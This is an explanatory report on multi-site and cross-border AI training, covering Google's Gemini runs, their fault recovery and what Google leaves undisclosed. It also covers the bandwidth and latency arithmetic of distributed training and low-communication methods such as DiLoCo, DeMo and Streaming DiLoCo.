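# AI training runs spread over several data centers, countries and continents: the documented cases

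## What it takes to train one model in several places

Developers usually train a large AI model by running one computation on thousands of specialized chips in a single data center for weeks or months. In recent years some, including Google and OpenAI, have spread that computation over several data centers, and a few groups have run it on machines in several countries at once. The start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research have trained smaller models using chips on different continents that communicated at ordinary internet speeds.

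Large companies split training across sites mostly to get enough electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the demand of the largest runs at well above 100 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 80,000 households, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which would be hard to get at one site. Small groups do it because they usually own no large data center and hope to pool other people's machines.

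A training run is the whole computation that produces or updates one model's weights, or parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. A multi-site run uses chips in more than one data center, and a cross-border run uses chips in more than one country.

### One update, repeated a few million times

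A language model learns from text in the form of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chips take a batch of text and push it through the model's layers, one after another. This forward pass yields a prediction for each next token, and a comparison with the real text gives an error. A backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse and computes, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight moved a little. The resulting list, one number per weight, is the gradient. An optimizer (a fixed rule; a common one goes by the name of Adam) uses the gradient to shift every weight slightly, and the cycle, which OpenAI's *Techniques for training large neural networks* (2022) sets out in plain terms, starts again with the next batch. In its simplest form the update is

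w(new) = w(old) − η · g

where w stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for a small step size.

*The Life of a Token* (2026) puts the batch for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, at about 3.2 million tokens, so each update used as much text as 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open 70-billion-parameter model from Switzerland, estimates that a whole run on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.74 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), and about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) once everything runs smoothly. A rule of thumb gives a similar FLOP figure. Each token takes about six operations per parameter, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, and 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion is 6.3 × 10²⁴.

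### What the machines have to send each other

No single chip can hold a model of that size while training it. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter in the 2025 Google DeepMind textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, puts the memory needed for training with Adam at ten bytes per parameter, so a chip with 96 gigabytes can train a model of at most about 9 billion parameters. Engineers therefore divide the work among many chips, and how they divide it determines what data the chips must exchange.

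In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups then exchange their gradients, average them, and all apply the same update. With K equal shares, the average (g₁ + … + g_K) / K is the gradient of the whole batch, so splitting the batch changes the speed but not the result. This exchange, called synchronization, keeps the copies identical. At every update, each group sends and receives one number per weight, regardless of how much text the batch contains. In the basic version, every group waits for the slowest to send its gradients. OpenAI mentions schemes that skip the wait but adds that they hurt learning, which is why most practitioners in 2022 accepted it.

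Pipeline parallelism divides the model instead of the data. One machine holds the first few layers, the next machine holds the following few, and so on. In the forward pass, each machine sends its activations (the intermediate results for every token) to the next one. In the backward pass, each machine sends back the gradients for the activations it received. No machine needs enough memory for the whole model, which suits people with small machines. The amount of data sent depends on the number of tokens and on the model's width (how many numbers represent each token between two layers).

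Pipeline traffic is not always smaller than gradient traffic. Llama 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, has a width of 5,120, so a batch of 3 million tokens sends about 15 billion numbers across each boundary in each direction, slightly more than the 13 billion numbers in its gradient. The research institute Epoch AI explains in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that pipeline traffic grows in proportion to a model's width while computation grows with the square of the width, so a larger model loses relatively less time to communication. Each machine has to wait for the output of the one before it, so engineers split the batch into microbatches to keep the later machines busy.

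### A gigabit link and the speed of light

Bandwidth is the number of bits a link carries per second, and latency is the time a bit takes to get from one end to the other. Bandwidth limits data parallelism before latency does, because each update sent between sites is as large as the model.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 32-bit gradients, and give each site a connection of 1 Gbit/s. Each site has to send one gradient's worth of data and receive as much again. By the formula that Epoch AI applies to internet training, one synchronization takes

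2 × 70 × 10⁹ × 32 bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 4,480 seconds

or about 75 minutes. The result moves with the assumptions. Gradients in 16 bits would halve it, and a line that sends and receives at full speed simultaneously could halve it again, which still leaves some 19 minutes.

Inside a data center, an update takes seconds. *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, in How To Scale Your Model, estimates that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 would take about 44 days to train on 8,960 of Google's TPU chips, assuming they reach 40% of their peak speed. With 15 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, that makes 3.75 million updates of roughly one second each. In a measured run logged by NVIDIA, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 15.57 seconds per update on only 128 GPUs, with about 2.1 million tokens per batch. The gigabit line needs 75 minutes for the exchange alone, nearly 290 times as long as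 that small cluster needs for an entire update. At that rate, the 3.75 million updates would take more than 500 years.

The obvious remedy is a faster link, which would have to carry about 4.5 Tbit/s to fit the exchange into a one-second update. That rate is ordinary inside a data center. By the figures in How To Scale Your Model, the host machines of one 8,960-chip group can together send about 448 Tbit/s to other groups. Developers can also enlarge the batch and make fewer updates, but beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, additional text hardly improves the gradient. A third option is a low-communication algorithm, which lets each copy of the model make many updates on its own between exchanges.

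Latency is harder to reduce by spending money. Light in ordinary glass fiber travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so it takes about 5 microseconds to cover a kilometer. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that every connection along the way also adds a fixed delay for loading and unloading data, so delays accumulate with distance.

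How much this slows a run depends on how often the run has to wait. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a run 100 times the size of xAI's Grok 4, the largest at the time, on 23 sites in the eastern United States connected by 4,800 km of fiber. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and each batch would take about 4.8 seconds to process. The signal delay over the whole network would be 24 milliseconds. Moving the gradients would take about 190 milliseconds more if the links carried 6 Pbit/s, six million times the capacity of the gigabit line above. Synchronization would then add at most 5% to the length of the run. Nobody has built this network, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the links would add points of failure and complicate the engineering. By this calculation, though, one wait per update is tolerable even across a large country.

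Distance slows training much more when a method waits many times per update. Tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix multiplications between chips, needs four exchanges per layer in the simplified model of *How To Scale Your Model*, and each exchange holds up the next step. For the 40 layers of Llama 2 13B, that makes 160 exchanges, which take 3.8 seconds at 24 milliseconds each. The computation for the same update takes about 0.3 seconds on 4,096 chips, according to the same source. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism within one site. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, names data and pipeline parallelism as the main strategies for dispersed machines.

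### Four degrees of separation

The sites that train one model can be two halls on either side of a parking lot or data centers on different continents. The delays below are calculated at 5 microseconds per kilometer, and the distances are examples.

| Where the chips sit | Distance | One-way delay in fiber |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings on one campus | 2 km | 0.01 ms |
| Sites in one region | 200 km | 1 ms |
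| Sites across one country | 1,000 to 4,800 km | 5 to 24 ms |
| Sites in several countries | 50 to 10,000 km | 0.25 to 50 ms |

The last row overlaps with the others because a border is a legal boundary, and two sites 50 km apart in neighboring countries are still a regional pair in engineering terms. An ocean makes training harder, mainly because it limits bandwidth. MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, has a capacity of 200 Tbit/s according to Epoch AI. Using the whole cable, sending the gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model would take a few hundredths of a second. Sending those of the hypothetical 72-trillion-parameter model would take almost six seconds, longer than the computation in each training step.

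Who owns the machines matters as much as how far apart they are. Kryś and colleagues reserve "distributed training" for a run across distant pools of compute with one central entity in charge, and "decentralised training" for a run on community-provided machines with no central coordinator. Dong and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "organizational" and "community-driven" decentralization. Others use the terms more loosely. Epoch AI, for example, calls its 23-site plan "decentralized" although a single company would own all of it. Kryś and colleagues also acknowledged in 2025 that no training protocol had become fully decentralized, so the absence of a coordinator is more an aim than a description. Runs can be distinguished more reliably by who owns the machines and what connects them. One company's multi-site run uses data centers that the company owns or rents, usually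 connected by private links. An internet run uses machines from many contributors, connected over the public internet.

Slow connections are a bigger obstacle for volunteers than for rich companies. Dong and colleagues put bandwidth at over 200 Gbit/s within a cluster, under 10 Gbit/s for community machines, and sometimes only hundreds of Mbit/s between distant clusters. A rich company can speed up the links between its clusters by laying fiber. Epoch AI estimates that a 4,800 km network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centers. Volunteers don't have that option, and at 60 Mbit/s, which Epoch AI takes as a typical home upload speed, one plain synchronization of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would take about 8 days. Contributors' machines also vary in speed and drop out without warning, and someone has to check that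 strangers did the work they claim.

### What counts as documented

Developers seldom publish where their chips are. Kryś and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centers, but note that the exact distances between the sites are not public. This report therefore has to rely on three grades of evidence.

A developer's technical report is the strongest evidence. It is still the developer's account, and outsiders can rarely inspect the machines, but its named authors give details such as chip counts and synchronization intervals, which other engineers can check for consistency. A developer's statement, such as an executive's remark in an interview or a line in a launch announcement, is weaker. It is good evidence that a run used several sites, but it is usually too vague to establish where they were or how far apart.

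An outside analyst's inference is the weakest kind of evidence. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini 2.5 is a careful example. Epoch AI assumes a run of 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on the model's announcement date. It divides this by what 8,960 chips could do in 100 days at 30% of peak speed to get 2 to 20 such groups of chips, which its researchers "suspect" stood in two to four nearby buildings, possibly all on one campus. Each step is reasonable, but a different guess about the length of the run would change the number of buildings. The hedge is in a footnote, while the main text mentions the "nearby datacenter buildings" as fact, so a reader who quotes only the main text will present a conjecture as a finding. A lack of published information is little evidence either way, since a company that publishes nothing about its sites may have used one or five.

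States that agree to limit training compute have to decide which state's total each run counts toward, and their inspectors have to know which buildings to visit. If all the chips are in one data center, both are clear from its location. But a run spread across three countries could stay below the limit in each country and still exceed it overall.

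## Google's Gemini models and training across its own data centers, from 2023

When Google launched Gemini, its family of large AI models, in December 2023, it disclosed that it had trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of the three sizes, in several data centers. It has never disclosed which ones. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first version, states that Ultra was trained on "a large fleet of TPUv4 accelerators" that Google owns. TPUv4 is the fourth generation of Tensor Processing Units, the AI chips that Google designs for its own use.

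The following week, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that the run had used "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", and that Google does not disclose how many. He said Google spread the run out to provide some resilience if one site has trouble with its power supply, and to get space and electricity for more machines than one site can hold. According to DCD, Google had trained earlier models such as PaLM 2 in a single facility.

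### One update across several pods

Google installs TPUv4 chips in SuperPods of 4,096, each made up of 64 cubes of 4 × 4 × 4 chips. An optical switch can link the cubes into a new layout in about 10 seconds. For Gemini Ultra, Google kept a few cubes in every pod in reserve, so that a spare could replace a broken cube and technicians could service hardware without stopping the run.

The Gemini Team used data parallelism across the pods and model parallelism within them, so each pod had its own copy of the model, divided among its chips. For every update, the chips in a pod exchanged intermediate results many times over the pod's fast links to compute a gradient for their share of the data. The pods then synchronized their gradients over Google's networks, within and between data centers. This was the only training traffic that had to leave a building, since the exchanges that distance would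 slow most stayed inside a pod.

Google's compiler, the program that turns the engineers' code into instructions for the chips, reduces the time the chips spend waiting for gradients. It schedules the exchanges in advance so that they overlap with computation as much as possible. They can overlap because the backward pass runs from the last layer to the first, so the gradients of the last layers can be sent while the chips are still working on the earlier ones.

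One Python process, called a single controller, directs the entire run. More commonly, every machine runs its own copy of the training program, and the copies have to stay in step. Google uses JAX, its library for numerical computing, and Pathways, its system for running one computation on a very large number of chips. Engineers write the training step once, as if for a single machine, and another tool divides it among the chips. The controller oversees all the chips, which helps when hardware fails.

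### Recovering from memory

The average time between hardware failures shrinks in proportion to the number of chips in a run. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a pod of 4,096 has a failure about every 11 hours, and eight pods have one about every 80 minutes. In a synchronous run, each failure can hold up every chip at every site.

Training runs usually guard against failures with checkpoints. The system periodically saves the model's weights to storage, and after a failure it loads the last saved version and repeats every step since then. The Gemini Team judged that this method could not keep such a large run productive. Instead, they kept redundant copies of the model's state in the machines' memory, and after an unplanned failure the system recovered directly from an intact copy. Data parallelism suits this approach well because all the copies of the model are identical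 after each update. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on large-scale computing, assumes that a single pod stored several copies, but the Gemini Team do not say where the copies were.

Google measured the benefit as goodput, which it defines as the time spent on useful new training steps divided by the elapsed time. For the largest job, goodput rose from 85% to 97%. Over 100 days, that would cut the lost time from 15 days to 3. The 85% figure comes from an older way of working, presumably that of PaLM or PaLM 2, though Google does not name the job. DCD's article instead gives the networking definition of goodput, the amount of useful data that a network delivers.

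In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. The Gemini Team expected this to affect training every week or two. Their system is deterministic, so the same step on the same data always gives exactly the same numbers. This let them repeat a suspicious step and look for the machine whose result differed.

### Gemini 2.5 trains through failures

Kryś and colleagues list Gemini 1.5 (2024) among the models trained across several data centers. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives the next detailed account. It describes a run on several pods, each with 8,960 of the newer TPUv5p chips, spread over multiple data centers. The pods again worked in synchronous data parallelism. The paper does not give the number of pods, which Epoch AI guessed at 2 to 20.

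Hardware failures interrupted this run several times an hour. Under the older approach, each failure made the system wait 10 minutes or more for healthy machines. The new software drops the failed "slice", a group of chips, and continues with the others. The changeover takes tens of seconds, and the run then continues at about 97% of its normal throughput until the slice recovers. If failures came three times an hour, waits of 10 minutes would waste half of the run's time, while changeovers of 30 seconds would waste 2.5%.

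The 97% figure is not enough to work out how many chips the run used. If speed falls in proportion to the missing chips, a slice was about 3% of the total, but Google does not publish the size of a slice.

The 97% for Gemini Ultra covers a whole job, while the 97% for Gemini 2.5 covers only the periods when a slice was missing, so the two are not comparable. Over the whole Gemini 2.5 run, the team report that the chips were computing 93.4% of the time. Changeovers took about half of the remainder, and rare failures of the new method took the other half. About 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats or rollbacks that the engineers needed for debugging the model. Without those, the chips spent about 89% of the time on useful new steps (0.934 × 0.955), which is lower than Ultra's 97%. Google may have counted debugging differently in 2023, so even these two figures are not strictly comparable,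 but they are not evidence that synchronous training became more efficient overall as the pods grew.

Finding the faulty hardware behind corrupted numbers could take many hours on earlier large runs, but took minutes for Gemini 2.5. The system immediately repeated any step with suspicious results and compared checksums, short numerical fingerprints, from each device to identify the bad chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats exposed real hardware errors, or about 15 corrupted steps in every 100,000.

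Whether a run can continue without some of its chips matters to Kurian's argument about resilience, because a synchronous run across three sites is more fragile than a run at one site if all three have to be working at once. The 2023 report describes spare cubes and fast recovery but no way to continue with fewer pods, while the 2025 report describes a way to continue without a slice. Google has not explained whether a run could survive losing a whole data center.

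### What Google has left out

Google has not published the number of sites, the distances between them, the countries they are in or the total compute for any of these runs. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* scores the company's answers to questions about Gemini 2.5 Pro. In those answers, Google endorsed an industry method for counting training compute but declined to give the result, arguing that a FLOP figure could reveal its approach to competitors and, combined with other details, help attackers. It also declined to give the duration of the run. Asked about hardware, it repeated the sentence about 8,960-chip pods in multiple data centers, and the Stanford researchers gave it no credit because it left out the number of chips.

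The same document includes a sample answer that the researchers wrote to show what a full disclosure of carbon emissions would look like. The sample places the training data centers in the United States, but Google made no such statement in the document.

For later models, Google has publicly described its training hardware mainly in model cards, the short documents that accompany each release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) names TPUs as the hardware and JAX and Pathways as the software. It describes TPU pods in general terms and adds that training "can be distributed across multiple TPU devices", which is true of almost any large model, but it does not mention data centers. The cards for *Gemini 3 Flash* and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* have the same wording, and the *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for hardware.

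Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Gemini 4 Argon* summarizes the 14-page model card and lists TPUs, JAX and Pathways, but does not mention training sites. A summary could easily leave out a phrase about data centers, so the omission is weaker evidence than the text of the Gemini 3 Pro card.

The general wording about TPUs in Google's model cards does not show that Google went back to training at one site. The same wording was already in the card for *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think*, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates to August 2025. Google's information about Gemini 2.5's training sites came from the technical report, a longer kind of document. Google still uses Pathways, which coordinated the earlier multi-site runs, but could equally use it for a run in one building.

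Google has said more about its newer chips. Google Cloud describes a pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips, the seventh generation of TPU, and calls Ironwood the silicon "behind" models like Gemini. At its 2026 conference, Google Cloud also announced an eighth generation and a new data-center network called Virgo, as part of the infrastructure that powers Gemini. These descriptions could refer to answering users' questions as well as to training, and Google doesn't say in either announcement where any particular training run took place.

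### Which campuses could have done it

*Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), a report by the chip and data center research firm SemiAnalysis, is the most detailed public attempt to locate Google's multi-site capacity. It identifies two regions where Google's largest AI campuses are close together.

The first region is on the border of Iowa and Nebraska. Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion are about 15 miles (24 km) from each other, and Lincoln is about 50 miles (80 km) away. Patel and colleagues estimate that Council Bluffs and Papillion together had over 500 megawatts of capacity in 2023, much of it for TPUs. They expected all four campuses to form a gigawatt-scale cluster by 2026, and report that Google was connecting them with high-bandwidth fiber. The second region is around Columbus, Ohio, where they expected three campuses to reach a gigawatt by the end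 of 2025. One of these, New Albany, already held TPUv4 chips, the type Google used for Gemini Ultra.

Patel and colleagues infer where Google could train, but they do not name the campuses that trained any Gemini model. They rely on their own database of data-center capacity, and they say only that they "believe" a particular building at Council Bluffs holds a vast number of TPUs. Their map dates from September 2024, after Google had finished Gemini Ultra. They describe the other three sites as still under construction then, even though they credit Papillion with capacity in 2023. The four-campus cluster therefore cannot have trained Ultra, though it could have trained a later model.

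Patel and colleagues wrote that Google used a program called MegaScaler to spread a synchronous run over several pods in one campus and several campuses in one region. If that is right, Google's runs in 2024 usually spanned at most one region, with sites tens of kilometers apart. They thought that Google could later link Iowa and Ohio, but doubted that MegaScaler would adapt easily to asynchronous training, in which sites do not wait for each other at every update. Google tested asynchronous training across four US regions in 2026.

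### Short distances, but not necessarily one country

Because Gemini's training was synchronous, the data centers were probably close together. Patel and colleagues estimate that a signal takes 43.2 milliseconds to travel between the US coasts and back, excluding equipment delays, and they consider that hard to overcome in standard synchronous training. Epoch AI is more optimistic about a network of similar length because it assumes long training steps with a single exchange in each. Google's design is closer to that assumption, since only gradients pass between pods, so latency alone would not confine Gemini to one region.

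Bandwidth is a stronger reason to build data centers close together. Companies usually connect data centers less than about 50 km apart with thousands of fiber pairs that plug almost directly into ordinary network switches. Longer routes need amplifiers every 60 to 100 km and much other telecom equipment. For a future model with 100 trillion parameters, Patel and colleagues assume links of 5 Pbit/s between campuses in one region and 1 Pbit/s between regions. Sending the full set of weights at four bytes each takes 0.64 seconds on the first kind of link and 3.2 seconds on the second. A synchronous run needs such an exchange at every update.

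The Gemini Team claims only that the latencies and bandwidths of Google's network are "sufficient" for synchronous training. That would be true of two buildings on one campus, and it might be true of Iowa and Ohio, roughly 1,100 km apart. "Multiple datacenters" can also mean neighboring buildings, as Epoch AI suspects it does for Gemini 2.5. Kurian's remark suggests somewhat more separation for Ultra, since spreading a run protects it against power problems only if the sites do not share a power supply.

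Even a firm limit on the distance between data centers would not show that a training run stayed in one country. Google has data centers in Belgium and the Netherlands that are about 400 km apart, much closer together than Iowa and Ohio, though this is not evidence that it trained Gemini there. The best reason to think that the Gemini runs stayed in the United States is that SemiAnalysis finds Google's largest TPU campuses there, in clusters that suit synchronous training. This is reasonable circumstantial evidence, but Google has not confirmed it.

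## DiLoCo and the methods that cut communication, 2023 to 2025

Google synchronized Gemini's pods at every update. Other research assumes slow links between sites and lets each site train alone for a while. The simplest such method is local SGD, named after stochastic gradient descent, the simple update rule given earlier. Each machine applies the rule to its own copy of the model for many steps. The machines then average their copies and continue from the average.

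*Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) proved that a run whose copies of the model synchronize only occasionally can learn as much from each gradient as one that synchronizes at every step. The number of exchanges can fall by a factor of up to the square root of the number of steps, so a run of a million steps might need only about 1,000. The proof covers convex problems, in which the error has a single valley. A neural network's error has many valleys, and averaging two copies that settle in different ones may produce a model worse than either. The proof therefore does not extend to language models, and whether the method works for them had to be tested by experiment.

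### One round of DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, adapted local SGD to language models. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication. Training proceeds in rounds, and K copies of the model take part:

1. Every copy starts the round with the same shared weights, w.
2. Each copy trains alone on its own share of the data for H inner steps, using AdamW, a common variant of the Adam optimizer. The default H is 500.
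3. Each site subtracts the weights it ended with from the shared weights: Δᵢ = w − wᵢ.
4. The sites average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_K) / K.
5. An outer optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared weights, which all the copies then adopt.

The difference in step 3 has one number per weight, so each exchange is as large as in ordinary data parallelism. DiLoCo sends less data because it makes fewer exchanges. Each copy keeps its own AdamW statistics. Sharing them too would have tripled the traffic without a significant gain in quality.

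Suppose there are two copies and a single weight, which starts at 1.00. After their inner steps, one copy has moved it to 0.90 and the other to 0.80. The differences are 0.10 and 0.20, and their average is 0.15. With an outer learning rate of 0.7 and no momentum, the new shared weight is

1.00 − 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.895

and both copies start the next round from 0.895. A learning rate of 1 would give 0.85, the plain average of the two copies, which is what local SGD does.

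The full method adds Nesterov momentum, which remembers the direction of earlier rounds. In the form common in software libraries, the outer optimizer keeps a running total v and updates it and the weights as follows:

v(new) = μ · v(old) + Δ

w(new) = w(old) − η · (Δ + μ · v(new))

Douillard and colleagues settled on a learning rate η of 0.7 and a momentum μ of 0.9. Momentum makes the steps grow when successive rounds move a weight in the same direction, and makes the moves partly cancel when the directions conflict. Plain averaging and an outer Adam optimizer both did worse in their tests.

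### How much data this saves

Data parallelism with 32-bit gradients sends 32 × H bits per weight over H steps. DiLoCo with b-bit transfers sends b bits per weight in the same period. The saving is therefore

H × 32 / b

When workers synchronize every 500 steps (H = 500) and send 8 bits per parameter (b = 8), DiLoCo sends 500 × 32 / 8 = 2,000 times less data than training that exchanges 32-bit gradients at every step. Compared with a baseline that already uses 16-bit gradients, it sends 1,000 times less.

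The effect on speed also depends on how fast the chips compute, so larger clusters at each site need faster links, even with DiLoCo. One 32-bit exchange for a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 75 minutes on a gigabit link, as calculated earlier, and an 8-bit exchange takes about 19 minutes. With 8-bit exchanges, NVIDIA's cluster of 128 GPUs, at 15.57 seconds per update, would train for about 130 minutes between exchanges, for a compute utilization (the share of time the chips spend training rather than waiting) of 87%. A group of 8,960 TPUs making one update per second would finish the 500 steps between exchanges in just over 8 minutes and then wait 19, for a utilization of 31%. It would need a link of about 10 Gbit/s to get above 80%.

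### The first experiments

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on models of 60, 150 and 400 million parameters, using a large collection of web text. In the main test, they trained a 150-million-parameter model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, then ran DiLoCo with eight copies for 128 rounds of 500 steps. They measured perplexity on text the model had not seen. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better for both. The losses below are the natural logarithms of the published perplexities.

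| Method | Compute | Time | Perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, ordinary training | 1× | 1× | 16.23 | 2.787 |
| Data parallelism, batch 8 times as large | 8× | 1× | 15.30 | 2.728 |
| DiLoCo, 8 copies | 8× | 1× | 15.02 | 2.709 |
| One copy, 8 times as many updates | 8× | 8× | 14.72 | 2.689 |

DiLoCo did better than data parallelism on the same compute while communicating 500 times less. The comparison somewhat favors DiLoCo, because Douillard and colleagues tuned its outer optimizer but left the inner settings unchanged. The last row shows that the same compute produced a better model when a single copy made all the updates one after another. The researchers acknowledge DiLoCo's lower efficiency as a limitation.

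Perplexity fell from 16.23 with one copy of the model to 15.18 with four, 15.02 with eight and 14.91 with 16, but was 14.96 with 64. Each additional copy brought its own data and compute, so the run with 64 copies used eight times as much compute as the run with eight, with almost no improvement. The advantage over a single copy grew with model size, from 4.3% for the smallest model to about 7.5% for the two larger ones.

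Two other tests matter for sites with poor connections. Exchanging weights every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. When each copy failed to send its update half of the time and continued from its own weights, perplexity rose by 2.1%. The machines, with 16 GPUs each, "were not necessarily co-located in the same geographic region", but the paper gives no locations, so it does not document a multi-site run.

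The largest model in these tests was roughly a thousandth the size of the leading models of 2023, and DiLoCo still made every copy of the model wait for the slowest one. Later in 2024, Prime Intellect used DiLoCo across three continents to train its 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1. Google studied an asynchronous version in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026).

### Fewer bits in each exchange

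Training runs can cut communication by exchanging data less often or by making each exchange smaller. Quantization sends every number with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 32. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, either a random selection or the largest ones (top-k). Epoch AI mentions CocktailSGD, which combines the two to fine-tune (further train) finished models of up to 20 billion parameters.

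Both methods discard information, and error feedback recovers some of it. Each machine stores the part of the update that it did not send and adds it to the next one. Suppose that two weights have gradients of 0.30 and 0.04 at every step and the machine may send only the larger. The second weight would never change without error feedback. With it, the unsent amount grows by 0.04 per step until it reaches 0.32 at the eighth step, and the machine sends it instead of the 0.30.

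*DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024), short for Decoupled Momentum Optimization, built sparsification and error feedback into the optimizer. Most of the team worked at Nous Research or the University of Texas at Austin. Unlike DiLoCo, DeMo synchronizes at every step, but it sends very little data each time. Each GPU keeps its own momentum, a running sum of its recent gradients. It divides the momentum into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers and applies a discrete cosine transform, the same kind of operation that JPEG uses to compress images. The transform concentrates most of the information in a few coefficients, and the GPU sends only the k largest from each block.

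The GPU then subtracts some or all of what it has sent from its momentum. The unsent part stays in the momentum, which therefore also stores the error feedback without using extra memory. When Peng and colleagues left out the subtraction, the GPUs kept sending the same coefficients and the model learned less well.

"DeMo: Decoupled Momentum Optimization" (2024) reports training models of about 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using 64 GPUs. A setting called k controls how much data each GPU sends, with lower values sending less. For the smaller model with k = 8, each GPU sent 7.5 MB per step instead of 637 MB, a factor of 85 less. The model scored 0.38 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short text, against 0.35 for ordinary training. For the larger model with k = 16, traffic fell by a factor of 44 and the score was 0.47 against 0.43. The lowest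 setting, k = 1, cut the larger model's traffic by a factor of about 700, but the score fell to 0.41.

The 85-fold saving applies only to the data each GPU sends. In DeMo, each GPU also receives the contributions of all the others, so the data it receives grows with the number of GPUs. With 64 GPUs, each receives about 470 MB per step (63 × 7.5 MB), compared with 637 MB for the full gradient. DeMo therefore saves much less when many machines take part and their download speed is the limit.

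Nous Research made a much larger claim for DisTrO, a family of optimizers presented in August 2024. In a preliminary report, Quesnelle, Rolnick and colleagues claimed a 10,000- to 100,000-fold reduction in communication. The project's description, in a copy on Ecosyste.ms, gives 1,000 to 10,000-fold and names DeMo as the "original seed research/idea for DisTrO". Peng and colleagues measured smaller savings for DeMo than even the lower claim. DisTrO may have gone further than DeMo, but the published DeMo results do not establish this.

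The savings from infrequent exchanges and from compression should mostly multiply, since the first reduces the number of exchanges and the second reduces their size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also says the two approaches will probably work in combination. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) combines DiLoCo's schedule with compressed momentum and reports up to 16 times less communication than DiLoCo and up to 3,000 times less than data parallelism. SparseLoCo, which Covenant AI used to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, also adds compression to DiLoCo.

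### Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo leaves the link idle for hundreds of steps, then sends the entire model at once while the chips wait. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues made three changes to fix this in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025).

The first method divides the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronizes them in turn. With two fragments and 100 training steps between exchanges (H = 100), one fragment would synchronize at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. Total traffic stays the same because each fragment still synchronizes every 100 steps, but for a model of 24 layers, peak traffic falls to an eighth.

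The second change is to continue training while a fragment is being synchronized. The local copy has changed by the time the synchronized version arrives, so the site mixes the two. If a weight is 0.88 locally and 0.895 in the synchronized version, an even mix gives 0.8875. Delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%, but Douillard and colleagues advise a maximum of five because longer delays hardly improve utilization. With this overlap and a large enough H, the speed of the chips limits training rather than the speed of the link, as *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) also notes.

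The third change is quantization to four bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent, which rounds each value to a signed power of two. Each site uses 32 bits to add up the numbers it receives. The quantization had no visible effect on quality, but setting some of the values to zero made the results significantly worse, especially when those values were chosen at random. By contrast, discarding half of the values in the original DiLoCo experiments raised perplexity by only 0.39%, and DeMo sends fewer than 1% of its coefficients. DeMo keeps what it does not send, which may explain some of the difference.

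In the largest comparison, Douillard and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with two copies and H = 100:

| Tokens | Data exchanged, data parallelism | Data exchanged, Streaming DiLoCo | Loss, data parallelism | Loss, Streaming DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | 441 TB | 1.10 TB | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| 100 billion | 1,767 TB | 4.42 TB | 2.52 | 2.51 |
| 250 billion | 4,418 TB | 11.05 TB | 2.45 | 2.45 |

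Communication falls by a factor of 400 in every row. The formula above gives a factor of 800 for 100 steps and 4 bits, so the 400 is consistent with a baseline with 16-bit gradients. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the loss was 2.26, compared with 2.25 for data parallelism.

Douillard and colleagues simulated the required bandwidth instead of measuring it on real links. For a training run of a 100-billion-parameter model to spend 95% of its time on computation, data parallelism would need 391 Gbit/s between sites, the original DiLoCo 49 Gbit/s and Streaming DiLoCo 1.1 Gbit/s. The simulation assumes that each step takes 4.9 seconds, so a developer who added chips to shorten the steps would need more bandwidth.

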